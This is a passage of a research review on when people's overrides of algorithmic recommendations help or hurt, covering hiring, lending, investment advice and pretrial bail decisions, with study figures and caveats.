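Managers might also have had a good reason to accept shorter tenure if the people they chose worked faster. Six firms supplied data on output per hour, such as calls handled, for about a quarter of all hires. A one-standard-deviation higher exception rate went with 0.11 fewer units per hour, against an average of 8.4, a difference that could be due to chance. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a gain of more than 1.7% of a standard deviation in output, so managers were not trading tenure for speed to any important extent.

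Output per hour still doesn't measure the quality of the work. The test mainly predicted who would stay and had little to do with speed, since greens, yellows and reds produced similar amounts once the researchers accounted for differences between firms.

The managers may also have had other targets. An employee of the test company told the researchers that recruiters always had to fill a set number of places by a set date and often had targets for short-term retention. A recruiter who needs 20 people by the first of the month may take a red applicant who can start at once. If the firm would lose more from an unfilled job than from a worker who soon leaves, that override helps the firm, even though it counts against the manager in the tenure data.

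Managers probably had less private information that was useful in these jobs than they would in most. The work was simple and individual, so fit with a team hardly mattered. The managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had few chances to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues warn that private impressions may be more useful in skilled jobs, and that restricting discretion could demoralise managers or waste the knowledge of the good ones. They mention capping the number of exceptions as a possible compromise.

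### Experiments in which recruiters keep the final say

Later experiments have randomised what recruiters see. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) ran two on a platform where a large language model interviews applicants for technical jobs and rates their skills. One involved 1,108 applicants for four jobs, all of whom had completed the AI interview. Some recruiters saw the interview report, the résumé and an automated résumé score, while others saw only the résumé and its score. All could shortlist whomever they liked. A hiring manager then interviewed the finalists without knowing which recruiter had chosen each one.

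46% of the finalists chosen with the report passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. The gap of 17.5 percentage points has a large standard error, 8.5 points, because only 140 people reached this stage. Recruiters with the report chose people who had lower résumé scores but had demonstrated stronger skills. In effect, they overrode a crude keyword-based algorithm more often because they had better information from a second AI system.

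In the other experiment, the platform randomly assigned 34,493 applicants for a junior engineering job to the usual process or to one that began with an AI interview. Finalists from the AI process had a pass rate 20 percentage points higher, but there were only 70 finalists, and the difference could be due to chance. Three quarters of the applicants invited to the AI interview never completed it.

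Neither experiment tested a shortlist chosen by the AI alone, so they measure only augmentation. Both end at the final interview and don't measure job performance. Two of the four researchers have positions at the company that runs the platform.

An AI can also interview applicants without recommending whom to hire. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The experiment drew on about 70,000 applications. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test, then decided whether to make an offer. Most of the firm's recruiters expected the AI's interviews to be worse, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*.

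Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of applicants in the AI group and 8.70% in the human group, a 12% increase. The share of applicants who started work was 18% higher in the AI group, and the share still employed after a month was 17% higher. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to be employed a month later. This suggests that recruiters did not make more offers by lowering their standards, since a smaller share of hires would then probably have stayed. In a 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the productivity of hires did not fall.

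This result complicates the case for discretion, because the interview is where a recruiter is supposed to gain private information. Jabarian and Henkel suggest that differences in how recruiters interview add noise to what the firm learns. The AI asked questions more consistently while still responding to each applicant. Recruiters gave less weight to the interview and more to the language test when the AI had done the interviewing.

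The experiment has no group in which an algorithm made the hiring decision. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, also notes that the experiment covers one provider, one labour market and one type of job. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that recruiters make less effort as the AI improves, so a recruiter with a very good algorithm can do worse than one with a weaker algorithm. Dell'Acqua based this argument on a formal model and tested the model by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés.

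### Experiments that include the algorithm alone

Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* describes an experiment in which an algorithm overruled experienced résumé screeners in randomly chosen cases. A large company hiring software engineers had trained the algorithm to predict which candidates would pass its interviews. Aka and colleagues report that it selected better candidates than human reviewers and gave more interviews to people from non-traditional backgrounds. The algorithm acted alone only at the résumé stage, since candidates still had to pass the company's interviews.

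Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, compared recruiters' assessments of interviews with an AI tool's. They advertised three technology jobs in the United States from April 2024 and received more than 3,000 applications. Professional recruiters and a widely used commercial tool separately scored 1,019 interviews. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting whether applicants had found a job a year later and how senior it was. These outcomes reflect success in the labour market as a whole, not performance in the advertised jobs.

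The recruiters' scores were noisy and biased. The scores and their accuracy varied with the time of day, and a recruiter's opinion of the first answer influenced the marks for later ones. Recruiters also bunched their ratings together, which made it harder to tell strong applicants from weak ones. However, they scored every interview without seeing the AI's rating, so the experiment measures how well they judge alone, not how well they choose when to override.

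## Loan officers and bank advisers working with a model

A lender can judge its decisions more directly than an employer can, because every loan makes or loses a measurable sum. A credit model predicts that result from hard information, meaning facts a lender can record in a standard form, such as income, debts and past payments. Recent models use a lot of it. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese small-business lender whose model used more than 20,000 variables from sources including the central bank's credit registry, records of personal spending and outside data vendors.

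A loan officer can add soft information. One officer at the Chinese lender noted that a borrower with a pending court case was the plaintiff. Another wrote that a borrower's son was willing to help pay the interest. Companies that sell goods on credit pick up similar facts, and *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reproduces some of their notes. One company had heard a rumour that a customer had lost its own largest customer. Another had an email in which a customer's employee explained that large bank payments had left the firm short of cash, but promised that it would eventually pay. The email could be a sign of good faith or of a firm about to fail, so an officer who has soft information still has to interpret it correctly.

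Officers also have to weigh hard information, and they seem to do this less well than a model. In a study by Liu (2022), summarised by Chen and colleagues, a machine-learning model outperformed the loan officers of a small-business lender. The officers used fewer pieces of hard information, tended to combine them in simple linear ways, and gave more weight to conspicuous facts.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether discretion helps. Costello and colleagues cite two of them. Degryse and colleagues found that discretion helped predict defaults beyond what public information could, while Puri and colleagues found that loans approved through discretion performed no differently from others. Wang (2014) concluded that loan officers, despite their biases, added value to an automated model.

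### Suppliers who could adjust a credit line

In late 2018, Costello and colleagues ran an experiment with Credit2B, a credit-scoring company whose clients are suppliers that let business customers pay after delivery (trade credit). Credit2B's neural network estimates how likely a customer is to pay on time and recommends a credit line, the most the supplier should let that customer owe. The researchers randomly gave about half of 428 suppliers a slider on each customer's page. The slider started at the recommended amount, and suppliers could move it towards "conservative" or "aggressive" if they had private information about the customer.

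Suppliers without the slider could also depart from the recommendation, though some needed a manager's approval. The slider made this easier because it changed the figure on the credit report that many suppliers had to file with each approval. Before the experiment, the amount lent differed from the recommendation by about 51% on average. That gap then grew by about 18 percentage points more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it. Suppliers with the slider did not noticeably change their total lending, but they made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases.

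Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more among suppliers with the slider. Their customers' credit scores from Experian, a separate company, rose by almost 3 points more on a 100-point scale. Sales orders rose by 0.68 log points more, which is close to a doubling, though Costello and colleagues describe it as a 68% larger increase. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 270%.

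The improvement in payment came mainly from private companies with no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. The slider made no clear difference for public companies or for private ones that used social media. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model was already using much of the public information about these firms, which left suppliers less to add. The published version, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), also reports stronger effects for customers without social media.

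When several suppliers were competing for a customer, those with the slider got worse payment results, although the evidence for this is weaker. They may have accepted slower payment to win sales, which the model did not account for. The sales data were totals for each supplier, so the researchers couldn't check whether the extra orders came from these customers.

Some evidence suggests that suppliers were using private information. They had written at least one comment about 18% of the customers whose credit differed most from the recommendation, compared with 6% of the others. However, *Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2020), a published discussion of the experiment, questions this interpretation. Suppliers should have the most soft information about customers they have known for years, but the slider changed lending to newer customers almost three times as much as lending to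 older ones. The changes also appeared larger for public companies than for private ones, though this could be due to chance.

Costello and colleagues address the point about newer customers in their own paper. Suppliers told them that they investigate new customers closely, and the model has few past payments by which to judge those customers. Another explanation, from Sutherland, is that the slider and the emails announcing it reminded suppliers of discretion they already had. If so, the experiment measures the benefit of prompting people to reconsider a recommendation more than the benefit of giving them more authority.

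Neither group followed the model automatically, so the experiment can't show whether suppliers did better than the model would have done alone. It also ended after two months, which may be too soon to see some of the losses from larger credit lines. Costello sits on Credit2B's advisory board.

### Car loans decided by a person or an algorithm

In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) observed an algorithm acting alone. In 2013, one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States introduced an automated system to decide which loans to make and on what terms. The lender randomly assigned each application to this system or to a human underwriter. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships produced about 140,000 loans.

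The human underwriters' loans earned an average profit of 26.4%, and the algorithm's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more (a 10.2% increase). The algorithm's loans were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default (a 6.8% reduction), even though their interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher.

Part of the gap came from an agency problem. The lender bought loans from dealers in auctions, so an underwriter had to make an attractive offer to win one. The lender's rules required an exception and a higher interest rate when a high-risk borrower wanted a loan worth more than 125% of the car's value, or $12,500 on a $10,000 car. To win the auction, an underwriter could therefore offer a risky borrower a loan just below that limit at a low rate.

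The loans fit this explanation. Human underwriters approved more loans just below 125%, charged less for them and accepted weaker borrowers. Among loans in this range, the algorithm's default rate after three years was 8 percentage points lower than the humans', and its profit was 7.5 points higher.

The algorithm's advantage was also larger when default was hard to predict. Among borrowers who had both a low credit score and high debts relative to income, its loans earned 4.2 percentage points more than the humans' loans, compared with 1.8 points among other borrowers. According to the published abstract of *Rise of the Machines*, people and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. An organisation that planned to automate easy cases and leave difficult ones to people would hope for the opposite pattern.

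Because the lender assigned applications at random and saw how each side's loans turned out, the comparison avoids the worst of the selective labels problem. It measures profit per loan, though, so a side that made more loans at a lower margin could still have earned more in total. The experiment also doesn't test overrides, because the underwriters and the algorithm worked on separate applications. An underwriter who saw the algorithm's recommendation might have corrected some of its errors or lost some of its advantage.

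### A lender that brought loan officers back

At the company Chen and colleagues studied, loan officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Chinese regulators then capped interest rates, so the company could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover the risk. The AI rejected so many applicants that the company struggled to grow, so it hired new loan officers and gave them the final decision.

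The AI now recommends whether to approve each loan and suggests an amount, an interest rate and a length, even for loans it recommends refusing. A loan officer then meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who handled the application, and can change any part of the recommendation.

Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of them. On average, the officers lent 162,000 yuan where the AI recommended 127,000, charged 14.5% interest instead of 18.2%, and gave borrowers 25 months to repay instead of 17.

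To value these changes, the researchers compared the actual profit on each loan with an estimate of what it would have earned on the AI's terms. In one example, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower took 100,000 and repaid it, which earned the company 5,933 yuan. The researchers assumed that the borrower would have taken half as much with half the limit, earning the company 3,491 yuan. They credited the officer with the difference of 2,442 yuan, or 2.4% of the amount borrowed.

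In the December 2025 paper, the officers' average effect on profit was −0.5% of the amount borrowed. The median was 0.02%, and 52% of the effects were positive. A few large losses pulled down the average.

The average became positive, at +0.2%, in a later analysis of the same number of loans from 2024, which Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) presented in slides on *The Value of Man in AI + Man*. The median was 0.18%, and 57% of the effects were positive. The officers' actual profit was 13,153 yuan per loan in both versions, but the estimated profit on the AI's terms fell from 13,377 yuan to 12,109. The researchers had changed their assumption about loans the AI refused. In December they assumed that the company would have lent to these borrowers at the AI's rates, though they acknowledged that the borrowers might not have accepted such high rates. In May they assumed that it would have lent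 the money at the average rate on the previous month's loans.

Suppose the AI refuses a borrower but lists a rate of 18%. An officer lends to the borrower for a year at 14.5%, which is also the previous month's average rate, and the borrower repays in full. Under the December method, the officer cost the company 3.5% of the loan, while under the May method the officer made no difference. If the company would otherwise have left the money unused, the officer earned it 14.5%, minus the cost of funds. The data don't show what would have happened to the money without the officer's loan, so even the direction of the officers' average effect is uncertain.

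Both versions also assume that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's terms would have defaulted on the AI's terms. Liu, in a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, considers this the most troubling assumption. If an officer lent 200,000 yuan to a borrower who could only manage the payments on the AI's 100,000, the officer caused the default, but the method would count it against the AI as well. This would make the officers look better than they were. The AI's higher rates and shorter terms could also have caused some defaults that the officers avoided, which would make the officers look worse than they were.

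The sample also has the selective labels problem, because it contains only loans that officers approved. Liu suggests that the company report how often officers refused applicants whom the AI would have accepted. Leaving out the refused applicants would matter little if officers refused fewer than 5% of the applicants, but would call for stronger caveats if they refused 20% or 30%.

### When the officers did better or worse

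Chen and colleagues also examined when officers did better or worse relative to the AI. They used the officers' written comments as a record of soft information, which most earlier researchers had to measure indirectly. The table gives the estimated difference in the officers' effect on profit, in percentage points of the amount borrowed, for conditions that appear in both versions of the analysis.

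| Condition | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote a long comment | +0.52 | +0.37 |
| Comment mentioned support from the borrower's family | +0.86 | +0.46 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.22 | +0.22 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | −1.05 | −1.00 |
| Officer was behind on approvals | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | −1.39 | −1.47 |
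| Officer decided during the busiest hours | −0.24 | −0.23 |

Soft information seemed to help most when officers approved applicants whom the AI had refused. In the December paper, family support and explanations of lawsuits were associated with significantly larger gains for these overrides than for loans that both the AI and the officer approved.

Officers did worse with applicants from their home province, possibly because they were lenient towards them. The company displayed each officer's approvals on a large screen in real time, and officers did worse when they had approved fewer loans than usual for the time of day. They also did worse in the last working hour on Fridays, when they may have been rushing to meet weekly targets.

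Officers added less value when a borrower already had loans elsewhere or worked in an industry the officer seldom dealt with. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the cases' complexity. Fatigue had smaller effects, with results dipping during the busiest hours and in the half hour before dinner.

These patterns may have other explanations. In December, Chen and colleagues treated a borrower's loans from other lenders as a sign of complexity, but in May they treated them as a sign of algorithm aversion, arguing that the AI is better at assessing such borrowers. These borrowers may simply default more often, and an officer who lends more than the AI recommends will lose more when they do. By this measure, an officer who doubled every loan without looking at the file would appear to add value when borrowers repaid and destroy it when they defaulted.

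The same problem affects the results on soft information. If borrowers with supportive families repay more often, any officer who lends them more will appear to have added value, whether or not the officer considered the family. The conditions in the table also explain very little of the variation in the officers' results. No analysis of a single condition explained more than about 2% of it, even after including differences between months, industries and officers.

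On 1 July 2024, the company began giving equal weight in officers' evaluations to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on loans from the previous 12 months. In the May version, the penalty for a shared home province shrank from 1.57 percentage points in the first half of the year to 0.31 in the second, and the second figure could be due to chance. The gain linked to family support rose from 0.20 points to 0.79. Once defaults counted against them, officers may have done fewer favours and made better use of what they learned.

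Under the new policy, the penalty for being behind on approvals grew from 0.60 points to 0.94, perhaps because the number of approvals still made up half of the evaluation. Decisions in the busiest hours were no worse than others before the change, but 0.60 points worse afterwards. Chen and colleagues suggest that judging quality as well as quantity takes more mental effort. However, all officers came under the policy on the same day, so other changes during the year, such as the six months of experience they had gained with the AI, could explain some of these differences.

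### Bankers who revise AI investment advice

Giving a person the final say over a recommendation can also affect whether anyone follows it. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. They built a machine-learning model that advised on these investments and showed its advice to bankers, who could change it before it went to customers.

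The bankers changed the advice substantially, but its average quality stayed about the same. This result differs from those of the laboratory experiments in which people made a formula's output worse. It also gives no sign that the bankers had private information that improved the advice on average.

The researchers then approached customers in the bank's branches and gave them money to invest. Each customer made investment decisions, received advice and decided again. The researchers randomly gave each customer the AI's own advice, the version bankers had revised, or the revised version labeled as coming from a human.

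Customers' final decisions were closer to the advice when a banker had been involved, especially for riskier investments. They followed the revised advice about equally whether or not they knew the banker had used AI, so they probably didn't think that a banker and an AI together gave better advice than a banker alone. A further online experiment suggested that a banker's involvement increased people's emotional trust in the advice without making them think it was more accurate.

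The extra trust helped customers in this case because following the advice improved their results. The bankers' involvement was therefore valuable even though their changes did not improve the advice. Yang and colleagues note that the effect could be "for better or worse", since a banker's involvement might also make customers trust poor advice more.

### Why the results differ

The experiments with suppliers and car loans don't contradict each other, because they use different benchmarks. Suppose a lender would earn 100 if people decided alone and 110 if an algorithm did. With the algorithm's advice, people would earn 105 if they had little discretion and 108 if they had more. An experiment like the supplier one would measure the gain of 3 from more discretion, while one like the car loan experiment would measure the algorithm's lead of 10 over people deciding alone. Even with more discretion,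 the lender would earn 2 less than if it allowed no overrides. Neither experiment measures that difference, and Chen and colleagues could only estimate it.

The type of credit also affects when an override is worthwhile. Suppose a supplier sells goods for $100 that cost $70 to make. The supplier gains $30 if the customer pays and loses $70 if not, so the sale makes money on average if the chance of payment is above 70%. A bank that lends $100 for $10 in interest gains $10 if the borrower repays and loses $100 if it recovers nothing from a default, so it needs a chance of repayment above about 91%. A supplier can therefore be right to extend credit to a customer whom a bank should refuse, even if they agree on the risk. Credit2B's model predicted late payment but left out the profit on the sale, so suppliers had a reason to depart from it even if they couldn't predict payment better.

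Suppliers may also have more private information. They deal with their customers regularly and may visit their premises, while the officers at the Chinese lender had a half-hour meeting. The car lender's underwriters received applications through dealers, so they probably had fewer chances than suppliers to learn about a borrower. This advantage may shrink as models take in more data, since suppliers in the slider experiment added little for companies that were active online. Credit2B introduced its neural network in 2017, and the Chinese lender's system already uses large language models and image recognition for some of its analysis.

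Incentives may explain why people with useful information still lent badly. The car lender's underwriters had reason to win auctions, and the Chinese officers had reason to approve more loans. Costello and colleagues couldn't observe how suppliers rewarded their credit staff. The Chinese lender had brought officers back to approve more applicants, so some of their generosity may have been company policy. In that case, the value of winning new customers would be an omitted payoff, and profit on the 2024 loans would understate what the officers achieved.

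How officers receive a recommendation may matter too. In a field experiment at an Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang (*1 + 1 > 2?*) found that staff made better lending decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes an experiment Lu also worked on, which encouraged loan officers to question the AI.

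## Judges who depart from bail recommendations

A pretrial risk score predicts whether an arrested person, if released before trial, would miss a court date or be arrested again. The judge decides whether to release the person and on what terms, such as a promise to return, supervision or a cash deposit (cash bail). Lenders can measure both kinds of error in money, but a judge has to weigh the harm of a missed hearing or a new crime against the harm of jailing someone who would have returned to court and committed no crime. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) note in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* a consensus that courts should avoid jailing people before trial unless the risk is high enough, because they have not yet been convicted.

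Most risk scores are simple. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which more than 40 American counties use, adds up points for nine factors, mostly past convictions and missed court dates. It rates a defendant's risk of missing court and risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags people with a raised risk of violent crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, in which the AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who fails has a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5.

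To turn a score into a recommendation, someone has to choose a cut-off. Albright (2025) points out in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that the same predictions are consistent with many different recommendations.

### A simulated algorithm against judges

The best-known evidence that algorithms could improve bail decisions comes from a simulation. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on past bail cases from New York City. Using the model to release some low-risk people whom judges had jailed, and to jail some high-risk people whom judges had released, could cut crime by up to 24.7% without changing the share of defendants in jail. Alternatively, it could cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

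These figures depend on assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved and what judges were trying to achieve. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan 2024) relaxes those assumptions. Its test allows judges to have private information and, within limits, their own view of how bad each kind of error is. A judge counts as mistaken only if no accurate prediction of risk could explain the judge's pattern of releases. Even by this cautious standard, at least 20% of the New York judges made systematic mistakes.

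Kleinberg and colleagues compared decisions made by their model alone with those of judges who had never seen its predictions, so their simulation can't show what would happen if judges could overrule it. Their model was also more complex than the tools courts use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one working example of advanced machine learning in this field, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

### Sixty-two judges who could overrule a score

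Angelova and colleagues studied judges who saw a recommendation. Their data cover 37,855 cases that 62 judges heard in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city had developed its own risk tool and tested it on local defendants. Like the PSA, the tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detaining anyone who scored 6 for a new arrest, which was about 16% of defendants.

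Judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 54% of those to detain and 12% of those to release. They still paid attention to the tool, since the share of defendants they released fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where its recommendation changed from release to detention.

The judges usually decided before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. They relied on a written report that listed the scores and the facts behind them, along with information the algorithm did not use, such as details of the charge and whether the defendant had a telephone. In about 10% of cases, a court officer had noted an aggravating factor, most often a threat to other people.

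Angelova and colleagues measured each judge's misconduct rate, meaning the share of released defendants who missed court or faced a new arrest. To estimate how the algorithm would have done alone, they extended the trend in misconduct rates across stricter and more lenient judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. They estimated a misconduct rate of 13.8% among defendants whom the algorithm would release and 14.7% among all defendants. They repeated this at other cut-offs to compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

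Judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 to 3.4 points. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% had a higher misconduct rate than if they had released the same number of people at random.

Simple averages show how judges could do worse than chance. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the people they released, compared with an estimated 14.7% if all defendants had been released. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, the rate for the other 17% would have been only about 9%, which would mean the judges jailed safer people than they released. But the 9% is sensitive to small errors in the other estimates. If the true rate for all defendants were 16%, well within the margin of error, the rate for those in jail would be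 16.5%, slightly higher than for those released. The share of judges who did worse than chance is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 97%.

The algorithm was not a very high standard for judges to meet. If the court had followed all its recommendations, the misconduct rate would have been 13.8%, less than one point lower than if the court had released people at random. More than half of the gap between the judges and the algorithm therefore seems to come from judges doing worse than chance. Angelova and colleagues also built a more sophisticated model, like the one Kleinberg and colleagues used. It would have lowered misconduct by only another 0.4 points, and 95% of judges did worse than it.

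Automating the decisions without changing release rates would have prevented about 300 cases of misconduct a year. Releasing every defendant, about 1,950 more people a year, would also have led to a lower misconduct rate than the judges' decisions did. Total misconduct would have risen, however, because more people would have been free to commit it.

The judges' priorities don't seem to explain these results. The law required them to consider only the risk of misconduct. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. When they grouped defendants by race, age, education or severity of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group. In a version of the analysis that relied less on extending the trend, at least 87% of judges did worse overall.

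### What the skilled judges did differently

Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance. Angelova and colleagues classed judges as low-skill if they had at least a 90% probability of being worse than the algorithm, and as high-skill otherwise. On average, low-skill judges raised the misconduct rate by 3.5 points compared with the algorithm, while high-skill judges lowered it by 1.5 points. A judge with an 80% probability of being worse than the algorithm would still count as high-skill.

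A background in law enforcement was the only characteristic clearly linked to a judge's skill. Former police officers were 25 points less likely to be in the high-skill group. Skill did not clearly vary with experience, gender, race, political party or how often a judge overrode the recommendations.

High-skill and low-skill judges responded in almost the same way to the facts the algorithm used. To test whether information the algorithm lacked explained their different results, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those facts alone. The two sets of predicted decisions would have led to nearly identical misconduct rates, both slightly higher than the algorithm's. High-skill judges' actual decisions led to less misconduct than their predicted ones, while low-skill judges' actual decisions led to more. This suggests that high-skill judges made good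 use of information the algorithm lacked, while low-skill judges mostly added noise when they tried to.

Low-skill and high-skill judges responded differently to some details in the written reports. Low-skill judges were less likely to release people with no telephone number or with an address in another state, though neither fact was a strong sign of risk. They were more likely to release people with an aggravating factor or a charge of violence against an adult, both of which predicted misconduct. These differences explain only a small part of the gap between the groups.

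Low-skill judges were also about 10 points more likely to require cash bail from defendants with the same risk score. To use cash bail well, a judge has to know what a defendant can afford, and the report did not include this. High-skill judges relied more on other conditions, such as supervision and treatment for drug or alcohol problems. If those conditions helped people stay out of trouble, part of the high-skill judges' advantage came from changing defendants' behaviour rather than predicting it.

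In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill group put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when deciding on cash bail, while the low-skill group put more on race.

Low-skill judges also reacted more strongly to shocking cases. Angelova and colleagues studied judges' decisions after they handled the case of someone arrested for murder or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually, a different judge had released that person. Over the next four shifts, low-skill judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rate barely changed. The extra detentions did not detectably lower the misconduct rate among released defendants, and release rates returned to normal by the fourth shift.

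Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid event. Albright suggests that judges may instead fear criticism more after a serious crime, which would make releasing anyone riskier for their careers. In that case, the judges' predictions might not have changed.

### A randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment

In the Dane County trial, court staff gave the judge the PSA only if the case number was even. The published analyses use 1,891 cases from the first year, each with a year of follow-up.

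The PSA had almost no effect on how often the judge required cash bail. The judge chose a signature bond, a written promise to return, in 705 of the 943 cases without the scores and 705 of the 948 cases with them. Imai and colleagues found little overall effect on missed court dates or new crimes. Some results suggested that the scores made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men, but these results came from small groups.

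Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the PSA did not detectably change how often the judge was wrong. The judge's decision differed from the PSA recommendation in roughly 25% to 30% of cases, and in those cases the recommendation was usually harsher.

Following the PSA automatically would have led to clearly more false positives, meaning people who had to post cash bail but would not have committed a new crime on a signature bond. It would not have clearly changed the number of false negatives, meaning people who received a signature bond and then committed a new crime. Which system is better depends on how bad each error is. The judge was clearly better if an unnecessary demand for cash bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime by someone on a signature bond. Below that ratio, the data did not show which was better. The PSA was not clearly better at any ratio between 0.01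 and 100.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the judge should follow the PSA only when all three risk measures were high, and even then the benefit was tiny. They used Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, to decide each case from the same facts as the PSA, and it too produced more false positives than the judge. Llama 3 is much weaker than current models, and it had none of the judge's private information.

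These results come from about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method until the full analysis is ready. They fit the wider pattern Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, in which risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

### How both studies can be right

Judges mostly did worse than the algorithm in the mid-Atlantic city, but in Dane County the algorithm did no better than the judge and was worse in some respects. One reason is that the studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, while Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations at the county's chosen cut-offs. A tool can rank defendants better than a judge does and still make more errors if its cut-off is too strict.

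Suppose that 250 of 1,000 defendants would commit a new crime if released on a signature bond. A judge requires cash bail from 200 defendants, including 70 of the 250. An algorithm recommends cash bail for 350 defendants, including 130 of the 250. The 200 defendants with the highest algorithm scores include 85 of the 250.

| | Cash bail | False positives | False negatives | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
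| **Judge** | 200 | 130 | 180 | 310 |
| **Algorithm with its own cut-off** | 350 | 220 | 120 | 340 |
| **Algorithm at the judge's rate** | 200 | 115 | 165 | 280 |

Using its own cut-off, the algorithm makes 30 more errors than the judge, but it makes 30 fewer when it recommends cash bail for the same number of people as the judge does. A study like the one in Dane County would favour the judge, and one like the mid-Atlantic city study would favour the algorithm.

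The two studies also measured decisions and outcomes differently. Angelova and colleagues counted people who paid cash bail as released, because they were free to miss court or reoffend. Ben-Michael and colleagues studied the judge's decision to require cash bail, whether or not the person paid. Angelova and colleagues mainly counted any missed court date or new arrest as misconduct, while Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed each outcome separately.

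The Dane County judge may also have had better private information. The judge read a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family and criminal history. In the mid-Atlantic city, prosecutors almost never attended and judges had usually decided before anyone spoke.

Finally, the mid-Atlantic tool was designed for local defendants, while the PSA is a national tool. The Dane County analyses cover only one judge. Even in a city where 90% of judges do worse than the algorithm, the one judge studied could be among the other 10%.

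### Recommendations change what a mistake costs

A recommendation may change a judge's decision without changing the judge's view of the defendant. Albright used a change in Kentucky law to isolate this effect. Before the change, court officers already calculated a score from 0 to 24 for each defendant and could tell the judge by phone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from low- or moderate-risk defendants, but it did not change how officers calculated the score.

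If judges care only about the information in a recommendation, the law should have changed little, since they could already learn the risk level. But if a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature. In Albright's model, a judge requires money bail when

p × (cost of a mistaken release) > q × (cost of a detention)

Suppose a judge expects four times as much criticism for a mistaken release as for a detention, and a defendant has a 50% chance of staying in jail if the judge requires money bail. The judge requires it if the chance of misconduct after release without money bail is above 12.5%. If the recommendation halves the blame for a mistaken release, the cut-off rises to 25%. A defendant with a 20% risk is now released without paying, though the judge's prediction hasn't changed.

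Judges became much more lenient after the law changed. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail, initially 31%, rose by 15 percentage points relative to the trend for high-risk defendants. The recommendation covered 90% of all cases, so judges still overrode it very often. To do so, they only had to give a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

Albright also compared defendants just below the high-risk cut-off with those just above it, before and after the law changed. The recommendation raised the share of lenient decisions by about 6 percentage points from 16%, an increase of roughly 40%. Part of this increase might reflect new information, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimated that judges were already considering it in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20%, the recommendation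 itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off.

Another test covered people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could already see that these defendants were low-risk, so they learned little from the score. Lenient decisions still rose by about 15 points.

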